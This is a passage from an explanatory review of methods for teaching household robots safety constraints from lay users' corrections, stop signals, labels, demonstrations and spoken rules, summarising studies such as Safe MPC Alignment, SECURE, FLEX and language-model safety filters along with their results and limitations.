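Over 50 simulated runs of the pendulum, the method needed an average of 11.76 corrections, compared with 240.38 for a method that treated the size and direction of each correction as exact. The simulated teacher knew the true constraint and never pushed the wrong way, so these results show how efficient the learning can be with a perfect teacher.

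The human teachers were 15 students at Arizona State University, 13 of them men, who were new to the system. In one simulated game they used a keyboard to steer a drone through a narrow gate, and in another they guided a robot arm through a slot. Each participant had ten attempts at each game. To succeed with the drone, they had to teach it to fly through the gate six times in a row without a collision. An attempt failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up.

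The same people then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. When someone took hold of the arm, it went slack, and the software read the direction they moved it.

| Task | Success rate | Average corrections in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Success in the pouring task meant getting more than 50 g of water into the sink. This criterion measures whether the robot learned roughly where to pour, but it doesn't limit how much water may land on the floor. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real task took fewer corrections because its constraint was looser and because people could see the arm better than on a screen. They attribute the slightly lower success rate partly to participants' caution in handling a real robot.

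Most failures in the user studies came from wrong corrections. One participant pressed "up" at the start when the drone needed to go down, and never managed to fix the mistake. Each cut removes weights permanently, so one wrong correction can eliminate the right ones. The software can average several corrections before it cuts, which helps with occasional mistakes. Xie and colleagues also propose allowing some slack in the inequality.

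### The boundary is accurate only where people corrected it

Xie and colleagues plotted the average boundary produced by participants' corrections in the drone game. It matched the top edge of the gate but barely resembled the rest. The targets were all higher than the gate, so the drone kept climbing and people kept correcting it near the top. They had no reason to correct it near the bottom. The drone passed its test, but it would have failed if the target had been below the gate.

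This is unsurprising. The drone's constraint had 20 weights, so the theory guarantees only that each correction removes at least 5% of the space of possible weights, and up to 28% could remain after 25 corrections. Even if every correction had removed half, the space would have shrunk by a factor of only about 2.4 in each of its 20 directions. The participants had taught the drone enough to complete its task, but most of the constraint was still uncertain.

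A home robot that always passes the vase on the left may learn a good boundary on that side and none on the right. It will look well trained until someone moves the armchair and the best route changes sides. Varying the task during teaching would help, as Xie and colleagues recommend, but the owner would have to know to test the right-hand side.

### What a stop signal means

Pressing stop is easier than choosing the direction of a correction. In Xie and colleagues' system, an emergency stop resets the robot but does not change the constraint. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) tried to learn from the stop itself in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*.

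The difficulty is that people stop a robot because of what they think is about to happen. If the robot is half a metre from the vase when the owner presses the button, half a metre may be too close, or the owner may have seen that the robot was not going to turn. The model of Poletti and colleagues therefore ties the chance of a stop to the danger ahead:

P(stop) = 1 − e^(−α × future danger)

future danger = danger now + γ × danger one step ahead + γ² × danger two steps ahead + …

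The numbers α and γ describe how cautious the supervisor is. Suppose the robot will hit the vase in ten steps, contact counts as a danger of 1 and α is 1. The supervisor then has a 10% chance of pressing stop at this moment if γ is 0.8, and a 56% chance if γ is 0.98. The software uses Bayes' rule to infer which features make a state dangerous, based on when the supervisor did and did not press stop.

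To see whether people behave like this, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot moving among hazards and asked whether and when they would stop it. The paper gives results for four of the videos, and in three of them the typical human stopping time was close to the model's. The test was generous because the researchers tried several values of γ and counted a match if any of them came close. The volunteers were also marking a time on a video, which is easier than pressing a button in time to stop a moving robot.

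### Early, late and missing stops

Early stops tend to make the constraint too conservative. If the software assumes a supervisor's γ is 0.8 when it is actually 0.98, it will treat stops made well ahead of the danger as evidence that the robot was already close to it. Xie and colleagues ran a related test with a simpler method, adapted from Poletti and colleagues, that assumes people intervene close to the boundary. As the simulated interventions moved farther from the boundary, that method stopped finding the right weights. Safe MPC Alignment remained accurate because it uses the direction of a correction and requires only that the robot was still safe.

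Late feedback is more dangerous. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre if half a second passes between the owner noticing the problem and the robot registering the stop. If the software places the boundary where the robot was when the signal arrived, the boundary will be half a metre too close to the vase. Safe MPC Alignment is vulnerable to this error because it assumes that the robot was still safe at the moment of correction. If the owner reacts after the cup has come too close, the software treats that distance as acceptable and may discard the owner's true weights. Shifting every signal back by a typical reaction time would help when the owner is surprised, but it would make the robot too cautious when the owner anticipated the problem.

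Poletti and colleagues' software records a run without a stop as safe, which speeds up learning but assumes that someone was watching. With α at 1 and γ at 0.8, an attentive supervisor has a 45% chance of not pressing stop one step before a collision, so a single run without a stop is weak evidence of safety. The chance of an attentive supervisor not pressing stop ten times in a row in such a state is only about 1 in 3,000. If the robot passes through the same kind of state ten times while the owner is in another room, the software will therefore rate the state as almost certainly harmless. Conformal calibration, a statistical way of choosing a warning threshold from labelled stops, can't replace the missing stops. A household robot would need to check that its user is present and watching before it learns anything from silence.

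### Labelling stretches of a run afterwards

A user who can't react in time could watch a recording instead. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this approach in constrained reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The software shows an evaluator a trajectory divided into segments, and the evaluator labels each one, marking it unsafe if the robot was in an unsafe state at any point.

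The software then has to work out which states in the segment were unsafe. The obvious method multiplies the probabilities that each state was safe, but over a long segment the product becomes very small, which makes training unstable. If each of 500 states is 99% likely to be safe, for example, the product is below 1%. Chirra and colleagues instead give every state its segment's label and train a classifier on the results. An unsafe state always gets the label "unsafe", while a safe state can get different labels from different segments. The software treats a state as safe if it appears at least as often in safe segments as in unsafe ones.

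If the robot goes through the same doorway in ten runs and later hits the vase in six of them, the doorway gets six "unsafe" labels and four "safe" ones, so the robot learns to avoid a harmless doorway. The robot errs only toward caution if the labels are correct and cover every state. Shorter segments reduce the error, but it is guaranteed to disappear only when the evaluator labels each state individually.

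In simulated tasks with obstacles, Chirra and colleagues used segments one step long, so every step needed its own label. In one of these tasks, the software asked about 7,892 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million labels. A script that knew the true cost supplied them, but labelling that many steps would be a huge amount of work for a person. Another task, circling inside a boundary, needed only one label for each of about 890 trajectories. At 30 seconds per trajectory, a person would still need more than seven hours. The trained robot was outside the boundary 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the best robot trained with the true cost. The software saves some effort by asking only about trajectories that contain unfamiliar states, but lay users have yet to try the method.

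### Typed corrections that change the features

Pushes, stops and labels can't add a feature that the designers left out, such as the distance to a laptop, but a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" can identify it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from researchers at MIT and New York University, uses such remarks to edit the list of features. Each remark responds to something the robot has just done, unlike a rule that the owner states in advance.

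The FLEX method passes the user's remark to a language model, which can edit the robot's features in three ways. It can add a feature by writing a short program to measure it. It can generalise a feature, for instance from the laptop to all electronic devices. It can also mask a feature that doesn't matter, so that the robot ignores it. The software then sets the features' weights from demonstrations.

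One of the paper's examples shows why generalising matters. A user has told a robot carrying coffee to avoid a laptop, and a phone lies in the same spot. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied. Then someone takes the laptop away, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone because it only had a feature for laptops. The user could not have known from the robot's earlier, correct behaviour that the phone was unprotected. When the user adds, "Don't spill on my phone too", the language model replaces the laptop feature with one for electronics.

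Twelve people from a university participant pool tested FLEX, and five of them had little or no experience with robots. They watched the arm in a simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers showed them a goal trajectory and asked them to correct the robot until its motion matched, so the participants were not teaching their own limits. Each participant typed five rounds of corrections for each of three methods. They gave FLEX significantly higher ratings for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted changes than they gave a method that could only add features. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

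In 105 separate trials of each edit, the language model made errors in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of masks. If those errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one error. A wrong mask is probably the worst of the three for safety, because the robot stops avoiding something and the user may not notice in time. FLEX also produces a score rather than a constraint, and it does not account for how strongly the user feels. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" contains no new feature, so the remark itself does not change the weight.

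FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to decide how broadly to apply a remark, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would also want to protect a phone. But an owner who says "not over that rug" may mean every rug in the house or only the one they inherited, and common sense can't determine which.

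## Demonstrations: inferring rules from what people avoid

In a demonstration, the user does the task by guiding the robot's arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steering the robot with a joystick, and the software records the trajectory. Unlike someone who says "not over that rug," the user doesn't state what to avoid, so the software has to infer a rule from where the user did not take the robot.

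If a user passes up an available path that is shorter or more rewarding, something on that path may be forbidden. Methods that infer constraints this way are collectively called inverse constraint learning.

### A rug on a floor of fifteen tiles

Suppose a living-room floor has three rows of five tiles, with a rug on the middle tile. The robot moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right, and loses 1 point for each move. The software includes this penalty but not the rule about the rug.

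| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | |
| **B** | start | | rug | | goal |
| **C** | | | | | |

The owner steers the robot from B1 to B5 through row A, which takes six moves. The straight path takes four, and every other path takes at least six. If the owner wanted the shortest permitted path, at least one of B2, B3 and B4 must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations. The detour gives no information about row C, because the path through row C also takes six moves. Each of the five tiles in row C may or may not be forbidden, which makes 32 combinations, so 7 × 32 = 224 constraints fit this demonstration.

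Other tasks narrow the choice. If the owner next drives from A2 to C2 across B2, then B2 and C2 must be allowed, and 48 constraints remain. A trip from A4 to C4 leaves eight, all of which forbid B3. A trip along row C leaves one, which forbids only the rug. The owner avoided something on only one of the four trips, but the other three helped by showing where the owner was willing to go.

All of this assumes that the owner had no other reason for the detour, such as checking whether a window was open.

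### A game between two programs

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned this inference into a game. A constraint here gives every combination of state and action a cost, and a policy's cost is the average total over its trajectories. One program, the policy player, looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The other, the constraint player, looks for a constraint that the robot's behaviour breaks and the demonstrator's does not. Together they try to solve this problem:

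maximise the robot's reward, subject to

robot's cost − demonstrator's cost ≤ 0, for every constraint in the hypothesis space

The software works towards a solution in a loop:

1. Start with any constraint in the hypothesis space.
2. Train a policy to maximise reward − λ × cost. Raise λ while the policy costs more than the demonstrator's behaviour, and lower it (but never below zero) when it costs less.
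3. Find the constraint with the largest gap between the average cost of all the policies trained so far and the demonstrator's cost. An extra term discourages extreme choices.
4. Return to step 2 with the new constraint. After a set number of rounds, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

Unlike an ordinary penalty weight, λ in step 2 keeps rising for as long as the robot breaks the constraint, so no fixed amount of reward can outweigh the penalty.

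Suppose the game on the tiled floor starts with nothing forbidden. The robot drives straight across, and the constraint player forbids B2, B3 and B4. The robot then tries row C, which the owner did not use either, so the constraint player forbids that too. Now the robot can only copy the owner, so no constraint can separate their routes. The game settles on forbidding eight tiles to protect a single rug.

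This is a good result for the demonstrated task. Kim and colleagues proved that with enough rounds the robot earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the demonstrator does. But if the owner later asks for a slipper from C3, the robot will not go there. Training often makes this worse by encouraging some randomness in the robot's actions. The robot then has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the demonstrator skipped.

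The learned constraint can also be too large for a different reason. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that such methods recover the unsafe set (states from which failure is inevitable) rather than the failure set (states where failure has already happened).

### Several tasks, one constraint

The remedy is to play the game on several tasks at once. The software trains a separate policy for each task but looks for a single constraint that fits all the tasks and that every demonstration obeys. On the tiled floor, if the owner drives over B2 in any demonstration, the software can no longer forbid it.

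Kim and colleagues tried inferring constraints from demonstrations with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one broke the constraint. From demonstrations of one task, the software inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the study's ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining them also failed. When the software learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered approximately the right walls.

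Identifying a constraint uniquely is much harder. The proof requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, which is 60 for fifteen tiles and four moves, and ten million for a floor robot with a million grid points and ten actions. No demonstrator's behaviour may be a mixture of the others', and each must have given up some reward because of the constraint. Four trips were enough in the rug example only because each tile was either forbidden or allowed, whereas in the proof, each combination of state and action can have its own cost.

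Kim and colleagues therefore consider unique identification the wrong goal, since a robot has no reason to visit most states. They prove that if the demonstrated tasks are a large enough random sample of the tasks the robot will face, the robot will be almost as safe as the demonstrators on average. Halving the allowed error requires about four times as many demonstrated tasks. Like the average cost limits in preference learning, this average guarantee can hide rare dangers.

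Choosing the tasks well should reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the software picks the next demonstration's start and goal points to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. After the owner's first detour round the rug, for example, a trip across B2 would be more useful than another along row A.

### Assuming that people take nearly the best path

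An earlier method makes stronger assumptions and gets clearer answers in return. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, assume that the software knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise and that the demonstrator came within a factor of 1 + δ of the best permitted result. The software generates many other trajectories for the same task, and one of them must break the constraint somewhere if:

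its cost < demonstration's cost / (1 + δ)

If the owner's paths are at most 20% longer than necessary, δ is 0.2 and the threshold for the six-move detour is 5 moves. The four-move path is shorter than that, so something on it is forbidden. If the owner's paths may be up to 50% longer, the threshold drops to 4 moves and the software can infer nothing from the detour, because the four-move path is no longer below the threshold.

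The software then searches for constraints of a given shape, such as a box, that contain no demonstrated state and at least one state from each more efficient trajectory. To check a state, it assumes that the state is safe and looks for a constraint that fits. If there is none, the state is guaranteed to be unsafe. It then assumes that the state is unsafe and searches again. If it finds a fitting constraint under both assumptions, it marks the state "unsure". B3 is marked unsure after the first trip round the rug and unsafe after the third. The "unsure" label is useful in a home because the robot can ask about those states.

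Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a cup, with limits on the cup's position and tilt. With seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations, all of the method's "safe" and "unsafe" classifications were correct. They also recorded five demonstrations from a person in virtual reality, and counted other trajectories as unsafe only if their cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. The software overestimated the forbidden range of one angle until the fifth demonstration, which included extreme values of that angle.

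The cost in that test was the distance the arm's joints travelled. A lay user guiding an arm towards a table is unlikely to minimise that distance, and may not be able to. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, point out that a joystick may move an arm only within a flat plane, which forces people into roundabout motions. Their robot learned to avoid these detours and finished a task ten times faster than one that copied the demonstrations. A constraint learner given the same data could mistake the joystick's limits for forbidden regions of the room.

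Kim and colleagues tested their software on imperfect demonstrations by adding random errors to the demonstrator's actions. The software no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the robot outperformed the demonstrator and was just as safe. Random errors are probably easier to handle because they tend to cancel out, whereas an awkward joystick can cause the same detour every time.

The demonstrations may also be unsafe. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people, most of them new to at least one of the teaching methods, recorded 168 demonstrations by hand guidance, joystick and gesture. About 4% could have damaged the robot or the equipment. At that rate, a set of 20 demonstrations has a 56% chance of including at least one unsafe one. A method that treats every demonstrated state as safe would then learn a constraint that permits unsafe states.

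### Inferring rules without a known cost

Software can infer a rule without guessing what people minimise by calculating how likely they were to follow the rule by accident. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) uses this approach for rules about arranging objects, and accepts a rule when that chance falls below 5%. Suppose someone puts every cup on the left half of a shelf. With random placement, four cups would all land there 6% of the time and five cups 3% of the time, so the software accepts the rule that cups go on the left after the fifth cup.

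In one study, 35 people saw eight on-screen arrangements of coloured blocks in a box, into which the researchers had built 12 rules. They made eight more arrangements that followed the same patterns, then described the patterns in their own words and in a simple logical language. On average, the software recovered 92% of the rules from people's demonstrations, while people included 61% in their written descriptions and 28% in their logical ones. The participants followed rules that they did not write down, although they were copying somebody else's rules and packing a box involves no danger.

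### Newer methods, mostly in simulation

Recent work on inverse constraint learning has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) initially treats rewarding paths that nobody demonstrated as unlabelled instead of unsafe. It then uses a measure of distance to identify which states on those paths can reliably be labelled unsafe.

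*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) allows for demonstrators who want different things, as members of a household often do. The researchers simulated ten trips by a demonstrator who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks, on a grid of 36 tiles where water was forbidden. The software worked out both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, since neither demonstrator had crossed it. It also marked several harmless tiles as forbidden that neither had visited.

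Some methods learn what is forbidden from examples of robots breaking the rules, but these examples are hard to collect safely in a home. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that generates them on a computer. The software uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would earn more reward, the software treats it as forbidden, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it.

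In four simulated mazes, the learned regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that had extra data. A robot using the learned regions spent between 4% and 9% of its time inside real obstacles. Some of this came from cutting corners, since even a robot that knew the true obstacles spent up to 6% of its time inside them.

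The method still needs a known reward, and its proof assumes a perfect demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all tested their methods only in simulation, with software as the demonstrator. Human data is scarce, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports finding no public set of human demonstrations for Safety-Gymnasium, a common collection of simulated safety tasks. Researchers study lay demonstrators in realistic settings, including care providers in a home (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, 2026), but that work is about teaching skills rather than constraints.

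### Showing the robot what is too close

The ambiguity shrinks if users also demonstrate what they don't want. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SECURE, a system that learns from both kinds of example and was tested on a real robot arm with lay users.

SECURE learns a control barrier function, which gives every state a number, h. This number must be zero or more in safe states and below zero in dangerous ones. The robot must also choose actions that keep h from falling too quickly. In a simple version, with k as a constant, that means:

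rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

Suppose h is the gap in metres between a cup and a person's arm, minus 0.3, and k is 1 per second. The robot may then close the gap at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap is 0.8 m and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m. At 0.3 m, the robot may not move the cup any closer. A filter can use h much as it uses the safety value described earlier, but h can come from a designer or a neural network instead of a calculation that works backwards from failure.

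Asking people to demonstrate real accidents would be unsafe, so SECURE uses "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through on the way to an accident. For example, a user might hold an arm as close to the robot's cup as feels acceptable to give a safe example, then move it closer to give a near-dangerous one. A neural network learns to make h positive in the safe examples and negative in the near-dangerous ones.

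When the robot is working, a filter samples possible actions from its policy and keeps those that satisfy the condition on h. It uses their average, or the qualifying action nearest the average if the average fails the condition. If too few actions qualify, the filter samples more widely. Like the filter described earlier, it needs a model of the robot's motion. The network's training does not ensure that a permitted action always exists. Yang and colleagues say that SECURE offers empirical assurances rather than an absolute guarantee.

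### Cutting tofu and serving coffee

In the first test on a real robot arm, the researchers themselves taught the robot to cut tofu with a knife while a person's arm was sometimes in the way. They supplied 450 safe states and 450 near-dangerous ones. SECURE completed the task in nine of ten runs, and the knife never touched the person. Two robots that learned only by imitation succeeded in seven and eight runs, and touched the person's arm in all of them.

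Those robots had no safety filter, so the test does not show whether a learned boundary is better than a fixed distance set by an engineer. Ten runs are also very few for a test involving a knife. Even if the true contact rate were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no contact in ten runs.

The second test involved 12 people who were not roboticists, ten of them men. Each guided the arm through five demonstrations of placing a cup of coffee. The robot then replayed the motion and paused at four points, where the participant moved their own arm to safe and unsafe positions and tilted the cup to safe and unsafe angles. This took less than an hour per person.

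In a later session, the participants reached for books while the robot served the coffee. The researchers varied whether the robot's motion and its safety boundary came from that participant's data or from everyone's. Each person rated three runs of each combination:

| Motion learned from | Boundary learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
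| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that combining pooled motions with a personal boundary may work best. One participant said that their own boundary matched their comfort zone exactly, while another felt that the robot with the shared boundary was aiming the cup at their face. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and when the motion came from a person's own data, the shared boundary scored higher on all three ratings. The study shows that lay users can supply this kind of data in under an hour and feel fairly safe near a robot that uses it. However, it had no condition without a filter and reports ratings rather than distances or spills, so it can't show how much of that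 feeling of safety came from what users taught the robot.

SECURE also depends on correct labels. The paper describes it as robust to noisy data, but the results in its supplement are more mixed. Yang and colleagues report that in a simulated task where an arm had to push a block without knocking it over, reversing 10% of the labels cut the success rate from 99.3% to 77.6% and raised the rate of falls from zero to 17%. With half the labels reversed, the block fell in only 3% of runs, which is hard to explain because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about danger.

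### Repairing a skill with questions

A user can also wait until a demonstrated skill goes wrong and then help the robot find the missing constraint. Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes at the University of Colorado Boulder developed a system for this called PARSEC, which they describe in *Asking the Right Questions*. The user says what went wrong and answers yes-or-no questions to find a matching constraint, and the planner tries again with that constraint added.

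The possible constraints form a tree. Near the top are general items such as "cup" and "distance", below them are combinations of these, and at the ends of the branches are complete constraints, such as keeping the cup at least 10 cm from a laptop. The software compares the user's words with each item, gives the item a match between 0 and 1, and scores each point in the tree:

score = sum of matches + (product of matches / number of items)

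Suppose the user says, "The cup was too close." "Cup" matches perfectly and scores 1, and "close" might match "distance" with a score of 0.8. The combination of cup and distance then scores 1.8 + 0.8/2 = 2.2, more than the 2 for "cup" alone, so the software asks about the combination first. Once the user confirms the constraint, the software fills in the actual distance.

The researchers applied PARSEC to faults made by a real robot arm in three tasks. The arm spilled a drink while handing over a cup, poured in the wrong place because someone had moved the container, and passed too close to a person while clearing a table. Eighteen people, from novices to experts, watched videos of the faulty and corrected motions and wrote a sentence about what should change. The researchers then ran the questioning on a computer, with those sentences as input.

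PARSEC needed fewer questions than versions that used only the tree or only the user's words, but the difference for pouring was not significant across all the sentences. Vague sentences led to more questions. The participants never answered the questions, and they had already seen the right behaviour, so the study measured how quickly the software could find a known answer. An owner at home has no video of the corrected motion to compare with. The tree contains only the types of constraint its designers supplied, and if the user rejects every branch, PARSEC stops without adding one.

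## Spoken and written rules

PARSEC could match a user's sentence only to the types of constraint its designers had listed. A large language model can interpret a much wider range of sentences, so the user can state a limit in everyday words before anything goes wrong. The robot still needs numbers and a location on the floor. "Be careful near the crib" doesn't specify a distance or speed, and the camera image doesn't label the crib.

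### From "be careful near the crib" to a slower robot

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, describe a system for mobile robots that covers every step from sentence to motion. It gives the user's sentence to a language model, GPT-4o, with a description of the robot's abilities and a few worked examples. The model then fills in a template with five fields. For the crib, it might produce this:

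| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | take care near an object |
| Object | crib |
| Buffer distance | 0.5 m |
| Maximum speed | 0.3 m/s |
| Maximum turning rate | 0.5 radians per second |

The owner mentioned only the crib, so all the numbers came from the language model. Feng and colleagues sort rules into three classes. Spatial exclusion rules keep the robot out of a region or a set distance from an object ("do not go beneath tables"). Kinematic modulation rules limit its speed ("slow down on the carpet"). Abstract intent rules, such as the one about the crib, are vague, and the language model has to determine whether each one requires a distance, a speed limit or both.

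Next, the system has to match the word "crib" to a physical object. One vision model can search an image for almost any object described in words, but it outlines the object roughly. Another draws accurate outlines but doesn't link them to the user's words. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap enough with the rough one. A depth camera measures the distance to each point inside the outline. The software uses these distances to place the crib on a 3D map, which it then flattens into a floor plan. The crib stays on the map when the robot turns away.

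The filter can now calculate whether the robot is breaking the rule. Leaving out the turning rate, the calculation is:

rule value = the larger of (distance − 0.5) and (0.3 − speed)

A value of zero or less puts the robot in the failure set, which happens only if it is both too close and too fast. At 0.4 m from the crib and 0.2 m/s, the value is 0.1, so the robot may continue. At the same distance and 0.5 m/s, the value is −0.1. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the buffer from the speed term as well. With these numbers, that would close the area around the crib to the robot at any speed.)

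Feng and colleagues' filter evaluates safety at each control step instead of computing safety values for every state in advance. It simulates 50 possible command sequences over a short period, scores each by its worst moment, and searches again around the best one. If the planner's command leaves too little margin, the filter substitutes the safest command it found. The simulated robot can drive at up to 1.5 m/s and brake at 3 m/s², so at top speed it must start braking 0.36 m before it comes within half a metre of the crib.

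This method adapts quickly to new rules but does not formally guarantee lasting safety. The filter checks only a short way ahead and tests a random sample of commands, so it can miss a safe sequence or accept one that becomes unsafe a moment later. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because the robot can stop within a few steps. Their argument is reasonable for a robot moving among furniture with nothing in its hands, but less convincing for one carrying a full cup of tea. The study also assumed that nothing else in the room moved.

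### Obeying a rule without finishing the task

Feng and colleagues tested the language model by giving it 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and returned a request for clarification in the other eight.

They then ran the whole system in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs for each rule or combination of rules. A run succeeded if the robot obeyed the rule, hit nothing and reached its goal within 35 seconds.

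| Kind of rule | Runs | Obeyed the rule | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area or object | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Do not go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near or on something | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Two rules combined | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| Vague intent | 10 | 100% | 60% |

The ten runs with vague rules used only two sentences, "Be extra careful near stairs" and "Fruits can fall from the trees". The robot obeyed in all ten but ran out of time in four. In two of these, the vision software had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a safe path existed. A robot that never moves would score 100% for obedience, so the last column better measures whether an owner would keep the rule switched on.

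These results came from favourable simulated conditions, in which the robot always had its exact position and its cameras and laser scanner had no noise. The route planner also received the map of forbidden areas, so it helped the filter keep the robot out of them. The paper reports a test of one rule on a real robot, "Don't go under the standing desk", in one cluttered office. The robot followed the rule and reached its goal despite noisy depth readings and some drift in its estimated position, whereas a filter that only prevented collisions let it try to cut under the desk.

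### Giving a rule while the robot is moving

Santos and colleagues designed their system for cases where an owner remembers that a rug is off limits only when the robot is already heading for it. Adding the rug to the failure set changes the safety values mainly for states near it, so the software corrects the old values instead of computing new ones from scratch.

The update still took about 3 seconds in their timing test. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the simulated robot would travel about 3 m before the filter enforced the new rule. Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid a floor mat and weights at 6, 9 or 12 seconds into its run. It avoided them when the command came at 6 or 9 seconds. At 12 seconds it was too late to avoid them completely, and the filter could only steer the robot out as fast as possible. A planner that received the same rule but had no filter already failed at 9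 seconds. Slowing down as soon as someone starts speaking would shorten the distance travelled, and the robot could do that before it understood the instruction.

The wording of the rule also changed what the robot protected. Santos and colleagues compared the area the robot marked as forbidden with the true area:

area ratio = marked area / true area

In the home gym, "floormat and weights" gave a ratio of 0.83, while "exercise station" gave 4.04, which closed off most of the room. At a ratio of 0.83, the more precise wording still left at least 17% of the true area unprotected. In a hallway, four descriptions of a rug all gave ratios close to 1, so vague wording seems to do the most harm when it could describe the whole room.

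The marked area can be in the wrong place even when the ratio is 1. If the robot marks 2 m² for a 2 m² rug but shifts the area halfway off the rug, half of the rug is unprotected. Santos and colleagues therefore also measured overlap, which was fairly low for all wordings because the software ignored distant parts of each object. They found that the low overlap had little effect on the robot's driving, which depends mostly on what is nearby.

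Drawing boxes around objects causes part of the inflation. Feng and colleagues tested the box method with their own filter in place of the original one. When the rule was to avoid an area or object, the robot ran out of time in 45% of runs with boxes because the marked areas were too large, compared with 5% when it used their outlines. With boxes, it also obeyed the rule in only 70% of runs.

Another weakness is that Santos and colleagues' software only adds regions to the failure set. If the camera misidentifies the umbrella stand as the vase, the floor around the stand stays forbidden. The vase's old spot also stays forbidden after someone moves the vase. A household version would need a way to remove rules.

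### A cup of water and a dry sponge

Those systems steer robots across a floor, but the rule about hot tea concerns an arm and depends on what it is carrying. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for such rules at the Technical University of Munich. The software maps the objects on a table and prompts GPT-4o about each one, given what the robot is holding. The prompts cover where the held object must not go (12 options, including above, under and around), whether the robot should approach cautiously, and whether it may rotate its gripper.

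For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers are that the robot should not move the cup above the laptop, should approach with caution and should not rotate the cup. The software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the whole column as off limits. A dry sponge may pass over the same laptop at any angle.

Caution changes how fast the robot may approach a boundary. Like SECURE, the system uses a control barrier function, h, which falls to zero at the boundary. In one demonstration the two settings were:

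normal: rate of change of h ≥ −h²

cautious: rate of change of h ≥ −h² / 4

When h is 0.4, it may fall by up to 0.16 per second normally but only 0.04 with caution, so the arm approaches a quarter as fast. The rule against rotating is weaker, and the robot may still tilt the cup. Brunke and colleagues found that a strict limit on rotation could leave the filter with no permitted command, so they penalized rotation instead.

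When a person remotely steered the arm as it carried water near books, it broke the rules 70% of the time without a filter, 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions, and 0% with the new filter. The language model had produced these rules, so the results show that the new filter enforced them well, but not that the rules were right.

Brunke and colleagues separately checked the language model's rules against more than 50 correct ones. When the software asked about one relation at a time, the model found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it produced were correct. When the software asked for everything at once, those figures fell to 78% and 29%. Most of the errors were extra rules, which make a robot overly cautious. The researchers adjusted the wording of the questions until the results were accurate enough, so the results could be worse in an unfamiliar home.

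The language model supplied all of these rules from common sense, without any user stating them, so the owner does not have to list every electrical device in the house.

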